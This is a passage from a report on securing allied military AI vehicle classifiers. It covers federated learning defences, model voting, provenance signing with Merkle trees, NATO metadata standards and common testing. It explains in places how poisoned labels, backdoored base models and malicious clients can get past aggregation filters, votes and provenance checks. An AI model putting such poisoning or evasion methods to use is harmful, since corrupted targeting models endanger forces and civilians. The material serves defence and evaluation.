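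The median more than halved the attack's success rate with one or two malicious clients, but cut it by only about a third with three. This is much less protection than the five-number example suggests. One likely reason is that honest clients' updates differ. If four honest updates are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, their median is 1.0. A malicious client that sends 1.9 moves the median to 1.5 without sending the largest number. The more the honest updates vary, the further an attacker can move the result while looking normal.

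The random choice of clients may also matter. With three of the ten clients malicious, the server would pick all three in about one round in 12, or about 17 of the 200 rounds. They would then be a majority of the five chosen and could set the median. A coalition could avoid this by including every ally in every round.

Hou and colleagues argue that outlier filters such as Krum work badly on radar because speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, makes honest updates vary, and the filters then treat them as attacks. The loss of accuracy appears small in their results without malicious clients. On MSTAR, Krum and the median were as accurate as plain averaging. On OpenSARShip, a collection of radar images of six types of ship, plain averaging reached 92.8%, the median 91.6% and Krum 91.2%. But an average loss of one or two points could hide a much larger loss for a client whose images differ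 from the rest.

The experiment was also an easy test, because all the MSTAR clients had images from one American collection. They differed in their mix of vehicle types but not in country, radar or labelling rules. Real allies would differ in all of these, so their honest updates would probably vary more. A filter would then be more likely to reject honest allies and miss malicious ones.

The defence that did best searches each client's update for unusual patterns, trains the clients on images with artificial speckle, and scores each client partly by how abruptly its updates change from one round to the next. A client whose score is too high has no influence in that round. An honest ally's updates could also change abruptly if it moved its drones from desert to snow, but Hou and colleagues did not report testing this. Their figures for the defence are also not entirely consistent. With three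 malicious clients, they report a success rate of 10.2% in the table's test but under 3% in another with similar settings.

All these results assume an honest server. In the best defence, the server also creates training images and sends them to every client, so an adversary who controlled it could poison all the partners at once. Allies would therefore have to agree on who runs the server and let others check its work.

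### Why secrecy conflicts with inspection

An ally that keeps its images at home can still reveal information about them through the model updates it shares. If an ally's update greatly improves the model's recognition of a new missile launcher, the server's operator can infer that the ally has pictures of one. Under some conditions, an attacker can reconstruct training images from an update.

Allies can use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates while still revealing the sum. Before sending their updates, the allies agree on secret numbers, called masks, that add up to zero. Each ally adds its own mask to its update.

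| Ally | True update | Mask | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7 | 8.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −4 | −2.9 |
| C | 0.9 | +5 | 5.9 |
| D | 1.0 | −2 | −1.0 |
| E | 11 | −6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The server can still calculate the correct mean of 3.0, but the masks hide the 11 that Ally E sent. The server also can't find the true median of 1.0, because the middle value it receives is 5.0. Secure aggregation in this form works with plain averaging, the method that gave the worst result in the radar experiment. Hou and colleagues' defence needs each client's own update, so it would not work with these masks.

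A partial solution is to divide the allies into groups. With nine allies in three groups of three, the masks could cancel within each group, and the server could take the median of the three group averages. The server would see no individual update, and one corrupted ally could spoil only its own group. But two corrupted allies in different groups could defeat the method, and an honest ally with unusual terrain would probably make its whole group look suspicious.

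Cryptographers have also developed ways for a participant to prove that a hidden update is below a certain size. In the example, requiring such a proof would stop Ally E from sending 11. It would not stop a poisoned update of ordinary size, and it could exclude an honest ally whose update needs to be large.

The best choice depends on whether the allies worry more about revealing their data to each other or about an intruder in one of their networks. A small group that already shares intelligence could let a trusted team inspect each member's model updates. A larger coalition may have to accept either less secrecy or a greater risk of poisoning.

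### Separate models that vote

In a voting arrangement, allies don't have to reveal their images or weights. Each ally receives an image of an object, runs its own model and returns a label. The label with the most votes wins. The allies need a common set of labels, and someone must still share the image with every voter.

Suppose nine national models examine a vehicle, and six vote "launcher" and three "truck". If one of the six was corrupted and would otherwise have voted "truck", the honest result would have been 5 to 4, so "launcher" would still have won. If two of the six were corrupted, the honest result could have been 4 to 5. A 6 to 3 vote therefore survives one corrupted model but not two. In general, if *a* models vote for the winner and *b* for the runner-up, the result survives *m* corrupted models when:

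*a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or *m* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

| Vote among nine models | Corrupted models the result survives |
|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 3 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 1 |
| 5 to 4 | 0 |

A commander could use this table to set a rule, such as requiring at least 7 to 2 before treating a vehicle as a launcher. A stricter rule would protect better against corrupted models but miss more real launchers.

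The guarantee is only that corrupted models didn't decide the vote, so the winning label can still be wrong. For example, nine uncorrupted models may all classify a convincing inflatable decoy as a launcher.

Voting can improve accuracy if the models make mistakes independently. If nine such models each chose correctly between two labels 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

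But voting can't correct a gap that most of the models share. Suppose only two of the nine were trained on images of launchers in snow, and these two recognise such a launcher 90% of the time. The other seven recognise it only 25% of the time and otherwise vote "truck". Even if all nine err independently, the majority would be right only about 21% of the time. In this case, the coalition would do much better to use either of the two snow-trained models alone.

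Giving the northern models more votes in snow would correct this. It would also give an adversary more reason to corrupt one of them, and the simple rule for counting corrupted models would no longer apply. As with the median, allies can't fully limit the influence of one unusual participant while making full use of its special knowledge.

### Shared pretrained models

The guarantee assumes that corrupting one ally or one source of data changes only one vote. This often isn't true, because developers usually take a pretrained model, called a base, and fine-tune it on their own images. If three of nine allies use the same base and an adversary has planted a backdoor in it, that backdoor could change three votes. A 6 to 3 result would then be no safer than a 5 to 4 one. If five allies use the base, even a unanimous vote is unsafe.

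The allies' fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, and when the trigger appeared, a commander could easily mistake the models' agreement for strong confirmation.

Shared training data causes the same problem. If Britain, Denmark and Germany each trained a model on Ukraine's frames, poisoned frames could change all three models' votes, even if the countries had started from different base models.

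Khlaaf and colleagues argue that building military systems on commercial foundation models gives adversaries more ways to attack them. They conclude that armed forces may need to insulate their AI from such models completely. This would be difficult for vehicle classifiers, because few countries have enough labelled military images to train a good model from scratch. If an alliance built and checked a shared base model itself, its members would be less exposed to outside developers, but any fault the checks missed would reach every member.

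The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, wants European allies to be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. Its concern is dependence on American technology and policy rather than poisoning. European models could make the votes of an alliance's models more independent if some members used them and others used American ones. But if every European ally adopted the same European base model, they would replace one common point of failure with another.

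If nine allies divided evenly among three base models, one corrupted base could change at most three votes. It could reverse a 7 to 2 result, but not 8 to 1 or 9 to 0. This assumes that the three bases have nothing in common. Their developers may have trained them on the same public images, and poison in those images could then affect all nine models.

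## Secure provenance: recording where data came from and what was done to it

Allies who vote on how to classify a vehicle can find out whether their models share a corrupted source only if someone has recorded what data each model was trained on. This provenance record needs enough detail to identify shared sources, and allies need a way to tell whether anyone has altered it.

### What a usable record contains

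The table shows a hypothetical provenance record for a training image of a launcher in snow, taken by a northern ally's drone.

| Field | Example | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | N-48213 | Whether two reports rest on the same image |
| Sensor | Daylight camera on drone 17 | Whether a known camera fault affects it |
| Time | 14 January 2026, 09:12 UTC | Whether the scene may have changed |
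| Place, and how measured | Grid reference from satellite navigation | Whether spoofing could have shifted it |
| Handlers | Drone unit, national archive, contractor | Who had a chance to alter it |
| Label, labeller and scheme | "Launcher", annotator 6, scheme version 3 | Whether another ally would call it a truck |
| Changes | Cropped on 20 January | Whether editing removed something important |
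| Release limits | Secret, releasable to two named allies | Who may receive it |
| Expiry date | Location: 15 January 2026; appearance: January 2031 | Whether it is still good evidence |
| Models trained on it | National model 4, shared model 2 | Which models to examine if the item is bad |

The image has two expiry dates because it shows both where a launcher stood one morning and what that type of launcher looks like. The location may be out of date the next day, while the appearance may stay the same for years.

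The list of models trained on an image is the hardest field to maintain, because allies have to tell the archive that supplied the image when they train a model on it, which reveals something about their programmes.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. With SHA-256, a widely used one, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An archive that keeps an image's hash can therefore detect a change to even a single pixel.

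An intruder who can change both the image and the stored hash can defeat this check, so the archive also needs a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the signer. An intruder who alters the image can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

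Separate signatures on every image would not reveal that someone had deleted a few hundred of them. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes of a whole dataset into one. For four images, where H is the hash function:

- leaf = H(item number, label, hash of the image), for each of the four images
- left = H(leaf 1, leaf 2) and right = H(leaf 3, leaf 4)
- root = H(left, right)

The owner signs only the root. If someone changes the second image's label from "launcher" to "truck", leaf 2, the left branch and the root all change. Removing an image also changes the root.

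To check that the second image belongs to the signed dataset, an ally needs only that image's record, leaf 1, the right branch and the signed root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. For a collection of 5 million frames, the size of Ukraine's, 23 hashes (736 bytes) would be enough. The ally could verify that a frame was in the collection without seeing any of the others.

### One image from camera to commander

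In the example, the drone's camera signs the image, time and position. The national archive adds the release limits and sends the image to a labelling contractor. The contractor's annotator signs the label together with the image's hash. The hash prevents an intruder from moving a validly signed "truck" label from another image to this one.

An engineer then crops the image, which changes its hash. The signed record of the crop includes the original's hash, so anyone with the original can repeat the crop and compare the results. Training software recomputes the dataset's Merkle root and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. Months later, the trained model labels a launcher in new video, and an allied commander receives a signed report.

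| Step | What the signer signs | Tampering that a check exposes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Image, time and position | Later changes to any of them | An inflatable launcher, a spoofed position |
| Archive | Release limits, with the image's hash | A wider release list | An officer's mistaken release decision |
| Labelling | Label and scheme, with the image's hash | A changed or transplanted label | A false label from the annotator |
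| Cropping | New image, original's hash, operation | Unrecorded edits | A recorded crop that removes useful detail |
| Dataset | Merkle root | Items added, removed or changed | Items that were false beforehand |
| Training | Weights, with the dataset's root | A model swapped or altered later | A backdoor learned from the data |
| Report | Label, score, hashes of the model and new image | A label or score changed on the way | An honest misclassification |

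The link between the dataset and the model is the weakest part of the provenance record. A developer could sign the root of one dataset after training on another. Repeating the training is rarely a conclusive check, because random choices and small hardware differences usually produce slightly different weights. A training log signed by the protected hardware that ran the training would be better evidence, but allies would have to trust the hardware's maker.

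*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) extends the same protection to the training software, the finished model and the test data. Without it, an intruder could corrupt a model through the software even if every image was sound, or alter the test data to hide the damage.

### "Poisoned Acoustics"

Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested both an attack on labels and a defence of this kind. The data were about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at Melbourne road junctions, which a small network learned to sort into six types. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". On average over three training runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

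The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings used for training. That share was probably enough because cars outnumbered trucks by about 30 to 1, so many correctly labelled car recordings already sounded somewhat like trucks.

Dahme points out that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect failures on a rare category, as with the few snow images in the earlier example. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying every one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

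That argument is sound, but the measured figures warrant some caution. A model that always predicted "car" would have scored about 84%, and the clean network did only slightly better. If it had recognised most trucks, the attack should have lowered its accuracy by two or three percentage points, yet accuracy did not change. The clean network was probably already misclassifying many trucks in other ways. The highest poisoning rate in the paper would also have required more truck recordings than the training data contained.

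A second test added a trigger patch to the picture of each poisoned recording's sound frequencies. The network misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without the patch, so the false labels caused the errors, as in the TNO test on military vehicles.

In Dahme's proposed defence, every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. Each leaf of the Merkle tree combines the recording's identifier, its label, and hashes of the sound file and the data computed from it. Developers can publish the tree's root in a log that accepts additions but no changes. Dahme wrote software for the tree that stops training when someone has altered the label file.

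Dahme goes too far in calling such cryptographic measures the only reliable defences against both attacks. The attackers Dahme considers include a compromised labelling company and a malicious insider, and either could enter the 48 false labels before anyone signed the dataset. The root would still match. Testing each category separately, which Dahme also recommends, could reveal the truck failure if the test labels were correct.

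### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI, including defence companies and owners of national security systems.

The guidance recommends most of the chain described above. Organisations should keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, and whoever revises an item should sign the revision. If an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own entry. Before each training run, software should verify the database's certificate, and a failed check should lead to a full audit.

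An append-only database can conflict with the need to remove old material, as NSA acknowledges. One solution is to delete an image but keep its hash and a signed note of the deletion. Investigators could then still find out which models had used it.

For public datasets, the guidance advises curators to publish a hash for every item and users to discard downloads that don't match. This would protect against attackers who buy expired web domains and replace the data hosted there, which can cost as little as $60 for one large dataset. Hashes are less useful for Wikipedia, where an attacker can make false edits just before a scheduled copy. The copy would still match its hash, because it would contain the false text from the start. Researchers estimated that such edits could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Holding edits back until reviewers have checked them would help more.

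Buyers of a pretrained model should ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Because this certification covers only known material, a developer who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. A buyer would learn more from the developer's list of data sources and the results of its screening tests.

The guidance also recommends content credentials, signed metadata attached to an image or video that can record its origin and any edits. They could help analysts who gather public footage of a war. But the guidance stresses that credentials alone don't show whether the content is true. Someone can also strip them from a file, and much authentic footage never had any, so their absence is weak evidence of tampering.

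### NATO's metadata standards

Three NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs) could carry parts of a provenance record. According to NATO, STANAG 5636 covers descriptive metadata that helps users find data, STANAG 4774 covers security labels, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind metadata to the data it describes.

Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, gives an example of a 4774 label from a 2025 exercise. The label contains the security policy, the classification "SECRET", permission to release the item to Australia, a creation date of 18 April 2025 and a review date of 18 April 2034. Software compares the label with a user's clearance before granting access.

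The two dates apply to the label, so they do not show how old the evidence is. An image of a launcher could have a label valid until 2034 even if the launcher drove away within the hour. Other metadata would have to record when the image was taken, who annotated it, how it was edited and which models were trained on it. STANAG 4778 can bind such metadata too, so allies could use the existing mechanism once they had agreed on the fields.

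STANAG 4778 also allows several labels on one item and different labels on its parts, so an ally could mark a report's text as more widely releasable than its image. Digital signatures, which are optional, let a recipient check that the label belongs to the data and that nobody has changed either. If there is no signature, an intruder who can edit the file may be able to replace the label.

Moving data between countries complicates the signatures. Isode describes software that converts a label from one security policy to another at a network boundary. If the original signature covers the label, converting the label invalidates the signature, and the boundary system has to sign the new version. The recipient then trusts the boundary system instead of the original sender. Keeping the original label and signature alongside the new ones would preserve the link to the original sender, provided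 the recipient is allowed to see them.

The standards are current, but countries are still introducing them. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) has the status "promulgated", or formally issued. NATO lists the label standard and the binding standard in a December 2022 profile for federated mission networks, which connect allied forces during operations. STANAG 5636 dates from November 2022 and appears in the catalogue of current NATO standards that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence compiled in August 2026. Czechia acceded to the label and binding standards only on 26 February 2026 and expects to implement them by 30 June 2028, according to Úř OSK SOJ's *Oznámení č. 5/2026* (2026), a bulletin from its defence standardisation office.

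NATO's technology agency, the NCI Agency, was still preparing to buy a labelling tool in June 2026. Its *Data Centric Security Milestone 1* (2026) describes commercial software for email and Microsoft Office documents. The agency planned to award the contract on 31 July. The purchase does not cover drone video or training datasets.

The Alliance Digital Strategy (NATO, 2026) calls for consistent data labelling, metadata tagging and access controls across allied networks. It is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they join federated networks for NATO-led operations, so NATO can require common metadata on those networks. However, the strategy's principles do not mention the origin of training data, so a country could comply with them without recording who labelled its images.

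### NATO's geospatial models

*NATO Tests AI Capabilities Within Geospatial Intelligence*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that NATO was testing eight AI models on its classified network. Giuseppe Nobile, head of the geospatial and space services section at NATO headquarters, wanted everything an AI system had processed to remain traceable. Reports produced with AI help might be called "GEOINT AI assessments" and would keep tags identifying the system. The article presents traceability as an aim of the programme and gives no results showing that the tags survived copying, editing or release to an ally.

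Such a tag would help developers keep a model's own answers out of the next training set, where they could pass for human labels. A commander would need more detail, because two reports tagged "AI-assisted" could come from different models analyzing the same satellite image, or from one model analyzing two images. In May 2026, Major General Lynch called for agreed standards for attributing AI-enabled products, according to Breaking Defense. To prevent double counting, attribution would have to include both the model version and the original image.

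### When the signed label is false

A digital signature identifies who vouched for a file and shows that the file has not changed since. It does not protect against an annotator who signs a false label, but it makes a second annotator's check more useful.

Suppose a contractor sends each of 1,000 launcher images to two of its 20 annotators, chosen at random, and accepts a label only when both agree. One annotator is an insider who labels every launcher "truck". The others make that mistake on 2% of launchers. The insider would receive about 100 images, and the other annotator would disagree on about 98 of them, so about two of the insider's false labels would enter the dataset. With only one annotator per image, about 50 would.

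The signatures would also expose the insider, who would be involved in 98 disagreements, compared with about nine for each honest annotator. This check doubles the labelling work, and it fails if the insider controls who receives which images or if the whole company is dishonest. For the most important categories, allies could send the images to companies in two countries.

Records of origin also make screening tools more useful. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 5,085 of 100,000 images, of which only 90, or 1.8%, were poisoned. If all 100 poisoned images came from one contractor that supplied 1,000 images, the tool would flag 90 of the poisoned images and 45 of the contractor's 900 clean ones, so two thirds of the contractor's flagged images would be poisoned. The contractor would also stand out, with 135 of its 1,000 images flagged, compared with about 50 of every 1,000 from the other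 suppliers. An attacker who spread the poison over many suppliers would be harder to find, but would first have to get into all of them.

Provenance records don't expose an inflatable decoy that every annotator honestly labels "launcher". Once someone discovers the decoy, though, the records show which other images were taken at the same place and time.

### What secrecy allows allies to show

The release rules that strip details from allied reports may also prevent an ally from sharing a full provenance record. NATO describes its data policy as balancing the responsibility to share with the need to know. The 2025 guidance also advises organisations in general to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. A one-word label from a secret image would then be secret too, unless an authorised officer cleared it for release.

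An ally can release some fields and replace the others with hashes. A plain hash hides little when a field has few possible values. If a scheme has only four labels, a recipient can hash all four and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the field before hashing prevents this, as long as the owner keeps the number secret.

With this method, the northern ally could release the item number, time and label but hide the sensor and place. If a strike later went wrong, investigators could ask for the hidden fields and the random numbers, and confirm that nobody had rewritten the fields.

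Before a strike, the commander needs to know whether two reports are based on the same image. A small multinational team with access to the full records could compare the reports and, if the images are different, sign a statement saying so. The commander would then know that the evidence was separate without learning who had collected it. Some countries may refuse to show their most sensitive records even to this team, in which case the safest course is to treat their reports as possibly sharing a source.

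### Whose keys to trust

A valid signature is useful only if the recipient knows whose key made it. A certificate authority provides this information by signing a certificate, a statement that links a public key to a person, organisation or device. The keys, certificates and authorities together form a public key infrastructure. For example, according to a NATO catalogue of security products, a labelling device called the *SDoT Labelling Service* needs a public key infrastructure fit to protect NATO SECRET information.

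Allies can share data without giving one country control of all the keys. A speaker quoted by AFCEA described an arrangement in which "every nation keeps its own infrastructure, but data can move between them". Each country could run its own certificate authority, and the others could accept its certificates only for that country's people and devices. An intruder in one country's authority could then impersonate that country's archive but not another's.

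Keys inside field equipment are easier to steal. An enemy that captured a drone might be able to use its camera's key to sign false images. The owner could revoke the key once it noticed the loss, but allies would still have to decide which earlier images to trust. They could not rely on the dates inside the images, since the enemy could backdate them.

A shared append-only log would help, because it records when each signed hash arrived. Suppose the log contains hashes of 400 images signed by the camera, and 40 arrived after the enemy captured the drone. Allies could set those 40 images aside and keep the other 360. If several countries held copies of the log, no single country could rewrite it without the others noticing. But a drone that had been out of contact before its capture might hold genuine images whose hashes had never reached the log, and allies would have to treat those images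 as doubtful.

A future quantum computer could also forge many of today's digital signatures. Dahme therefore uses ML-DSA-65, a US-standardised signature method designed to resist quantum attacks. The 2025 guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and NATO's strategy calls for faster adoption of quantum-resistant cryptography in general. The threat matters for data because a model's records may have to remain trustworthy for a decade or more.

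### Recalling bad data

Withdrawing an image from an archive doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Suppose the northern ally's launcher images turn out to have false labels. Investigators can use the image records to find the shared model trained on them, but three allies have since fine-tuned that model, and a fourth has trained its own model on one ally's automatic labels. To trace all five models, investigators also need records of which models were derived from which. The 2025 guidance therefore advises organisations to track training data through model lineages.

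A recall also has to reach people who received the image or a report based on it. At Minab, an analyst reportedly noted changes at the site, but the note never reached the users of the target database. With a list of recipients, software could send such a correction to each of them and record who had opened it, though someone would still have to act on it.

The surest way to remove an image's influence is to retrain the model without it. If engineers added the bad images late in training, they can restart from a copy of the model saved before then. Otherwise they have to retrain from scratch, and each ally has to repeat its own fine-tuning. In the meantime, commanders could keep using the model for other vehicles and send images of possible launchers in snow to analysts.

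Developers can limit the retraining needed after a recall by dividing the training data into ten parts beforehand, training a model on each and combining their outputs by vote. Recalling one image then requires retraining only one model. But if the whole dataset has only 20 images of launchers in snow, each model would learn from about two, so the system would be worse at recognizing rare categories.

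When the records are missing, an owner may still be able to test whether a model used its data. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) describes a method in which the owner slightly alters 1% of a sound dataset before sharing it. A model trained on the data should then give the owner's chosen answers to ten unusual test sounds, called keys. If an unrelated model had a one-in-50 chance of matching each key, and its answers were independent, the chance of it matching at least five of the ten would be less than one in a million.

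This is defensive poisoning, and allies would have to agree to it because a screening tool might flag the altered items as an attack. The experiments also assumed that the suspect model had the same design as the owner's. Even a clear match would show only that the model was trained on the dataset, so the owner would still need a record of which version contained the bad items.

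## Common evaluation of national models

A record of training data can show that two allies relied on the same images, but not how often either ally's model is right. To find that out, the allies have to test their models in the same way. A commander with two contradictory reports, as in Lynch's example, could then give more weight to the model that had done better on similar vehicles in similar conditions.

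### What allies would have to agree on

| Subject | Question to settle | What happens if allies leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Is a truck-mounted launcher a launcher, a truck or both? | One model loses marks for a correct answer |
| Test conditions | Which terrain, weather, sensors and viewing angles? | A summer test hides failures in snow |
| Cost of each error | How many false alarms are as bad as one missed launcher? | A single score mixes minor and grave errors |
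| Thresholds | At what score does each model report an object? | A model with a high threshold seems unable to find launchers |
| Reporting format | Which results do allies receive, and in how much detail? | Nobody can compare two test reports |
| Retesting | Which changes to a model or mission require a new test? | The certificate describes a version that is no longer in use |

The most detailed public advice on test conditions is *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation). It is probably the white paper that, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024. It recommends testing on data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, and taking the same care over the custody and provenance of that data as with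 training data. Current practice often falls short of this. According to the European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks*, developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets.

A good model can still fail once it is part of a larger system. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), therefore separates four levels of testing: the model alone, the model within its system, the system with its human users, and realistic missions against a realistic adversary. Allies could share results from the first level, but each would have to repeat much of the rest with its own equipment and staff.

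Allies may find it hard to agree even on a reporting format. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod et al., 2025) found that after decades of work to make their forces compatible, allies still have no agreed formats for collecting and communicating the results.

The costs of the two kinds of error determine the best threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed launcher and *p* the probability that a vehicle is a launcher. Reporting the vehicle then has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring it has an average cost of *pM*. Reporting is the better choice when:

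*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 4/5, or 80%, if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Allies are unlikely to agree on how bad each error is, because that depends on the mission and on political judgement. They don't have to agree if each test report gives the error rates at several thresholds, so that every ally can apply its own judgement. But this way of setting the threshold works only if a score of 80% corresponds to a probability of about 80%.

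### Two models that both report 90%

To measure calibration, testers group a model's answers into bands with similar scores and compare the average score in each band with the share of answers that are right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

calibration error = (*n*₁ / *N*) × |*a*₁ − *s*₁| + (*n*₂ / *N*) × |*a*₂ − *s*₂| + …

*n*₁ is the number of answers in the first band, *s*₁ is their average score, and *a*₁ is the share that are right. The other bands use the same notation. *N* is the total number of answers. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction.

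The table shows invented results for two national models on the same 1,000 vehicles.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a score of 90% | 500 | 900 |
| Right answers among them | 445 (89%) | 693 (77%) |
| Answers with a score of 60% | 500 | 100 |
| Right answers among them | 305 (61%) | 57 (57%) |
| Right answers overall | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |
| Calibration error | 1 point | 12 points |

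For Model B, the calculation is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 3 = 12 percentage points. Although the two models are equally accurate overall, a commander who requires 80% certainty could act on a 90% score from Model A but should not act on one from Model B.

Engineers can correct Model B without retraining it by changing its software to display 77% instead of 90%. Model A would still be more useful because it separates 500 fairly reliable answers from 500 doubtful ones, while Model B gives nearly every vehicle the same score.

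A low overall calibration error can also hide dangerous overconfidence in one condition. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence score of 90% and correctly classifies 855 of 900 vehicles in summer and 45 of 100 in snow. It is right 90% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero, but in snow alone the error is 45 percentage points. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately for each condition, and again when the proportions of military and civilian vehicles change.

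Small samples make this difficult. If a band contains 100 answers and the model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance.

### How many tests are enough

A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent tests without an error, which falls just below 5% at *n* = 299. A model with a higher error rate would be less likely to pass. Testers who see no errors in about 300 tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. For other sample sizes, *n* tests without an error support a claim, at the same confidence, that the error rate is under about 3/*n*.

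The claim covers only the mixture of conditions in the test. To make the same claim separately for each of ten conditions, such as snow, woodland and smoke, testers need about 3,000 images in total. Each of the ten claims would still have a 5% risk of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all ten are true, testers would need about 530 images per condition, or 5,300 in total.

A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good models. The table shows how often a model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass in all ten conditions. Every row supports the same claim of an error rate under 1%, with 95% confidence for each condition.

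| Errors allowed per condition | Images per condition | Images in total | Chance that the good model passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 42% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 92% |

With 2,990 images, the test would nearly always reject a model ten times better than the standard requires. Developers might be tempted to resubmit the same model until it passed. Allowing up to three errors per condition avoids most of these false rejections but requires more than twice as many images.

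These calculations also assume independent tests. Three hundred neighbouring video frames of one launcher are much closer to one test than to 300. Testers also need separate samples of launchers and other vehicles, because missed launchers and false alarms have different consequences. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for some uses, because in the earlier district with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, about a third of all alarms would be false.

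Few countries will have images of 300 different launchers in snow. A country that tests its model on 30 images and finds no errors can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is under about 10%. Pooling test images across the alliance would help more here than a better statistical method.

### Testing for deliberate faults

Even 3,000 ordinary test images are unlikely to expose a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. Testers rarely know what the trigger is, so they usually can't add it themselves.

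The number of possible triggers is very large. A 3-by-3 square of black or white pixels has 512 possible patterns, and a 5-by-5 square has more than 33 million. Some backdoors respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which makes the search easier. But failing to find a trigger doesn't justify claiming a failure rate "under 1%", because that claim depends on a random sample of conditions, whereas an adversary would choose a pattern that causes the failure.

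In adversarial testing, testers deliberately look for such failures. They can photograph the same vehicles with and without printed patterns, add noise or camouflage, and count how often the label changes. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties* recommends that testers control the input data so they can try atypical and altered inputs as well as typical ones. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* adds red teams, which attack a system's design and the assumptions behind it. A US checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, asks developers whether they have tested for adversarial attack, drift and data poisoning.

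Knowing that a model has been red-teamed is of little use without details. A red team will usually find more faults if it can inspect the weights, rather than only submit images and read the labels, and if it has a year rather than a week. A useful report would state what access the team had, how long it worked, which attacks it tried and how often each succeeded. Allies would also need to scan the training data for poison where its owner permits this, because even a skilled red team may not guess the trigger.

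### Testing without revealing secrets

A common test requires someone to bring models and images together, but allies may want to keep both secret. There are three main ways to run such a test.

| Design | Who sees the test images | Who sees the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test set | Every participating ally | Its owner | Developers can tune models to the test |
| Neutral laboratory with sealed models | The laboratory | Its owner | The laboratory holds every ally's test images |
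| Mutual recognition of national tests | The country that runs the test | The country that runs the test | National tests may differ in difficulty |

A shared test set is the simplest design, but each ally has to release some images to all the others. The test set also becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody trains a model on it. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of a model that are all right 80% of the time. On 300 test images, chance typically shifts a version's score by about 2 points up or down. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. A developer who submitted only that version would report an improvement that did not exist. Allies could limit this by restricting the number of attempts and regularly replacing images.

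Each ally's model also has an advantage on the images that ally contributed, because they resemble its training data. Excluding those images when scoring that ally's model would remove most of the advantage.

Each ally would submit an encrypted model to a neutral laboratory, where it would run only on protected hardware. The laboratory would test the model on images that its owner never sees and return the results. The allies could first record a hash of the test set, so that an inspector could later verify that every model had been tested on the same images.

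This design protects secrets best as long as the laboratory is secure, but it makes faults harder to investigate. A developer who learns only that a model failed in snow doesn't know which vehicles it confused. If the laboratory revealed the images, the developer could fix the model but also tune it to the test. Sealing the model also keeps red teams from inspecting its weights. The owner's red team could do that instead, but allies would then have to trust its report.

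They would also have to decide who runs the laboratory. ECFR proposes an independent multinational authority to certify, manage and distribute the software of a shared command system, so that no single state controls it. A similar authority could run the test laboratory, although ECFR's proposal covers software architecture, not classifier tests.

Under mutual recognition, each country tests its own models by a common procedure and the others accept the certificate. This is the easiest design to introduce because no country has to share its images or weights. European governments are already working towards common tests for simpler products. Defence Industry Europe reported in March 2026 that the European Defence Agency would coordinate a €50 million programme to harmonise tests of 155mm ammunition. However, an ammunition design is much more stable than a model that engineers may retrain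 every month. Each country also has an incentive to pass its own products.

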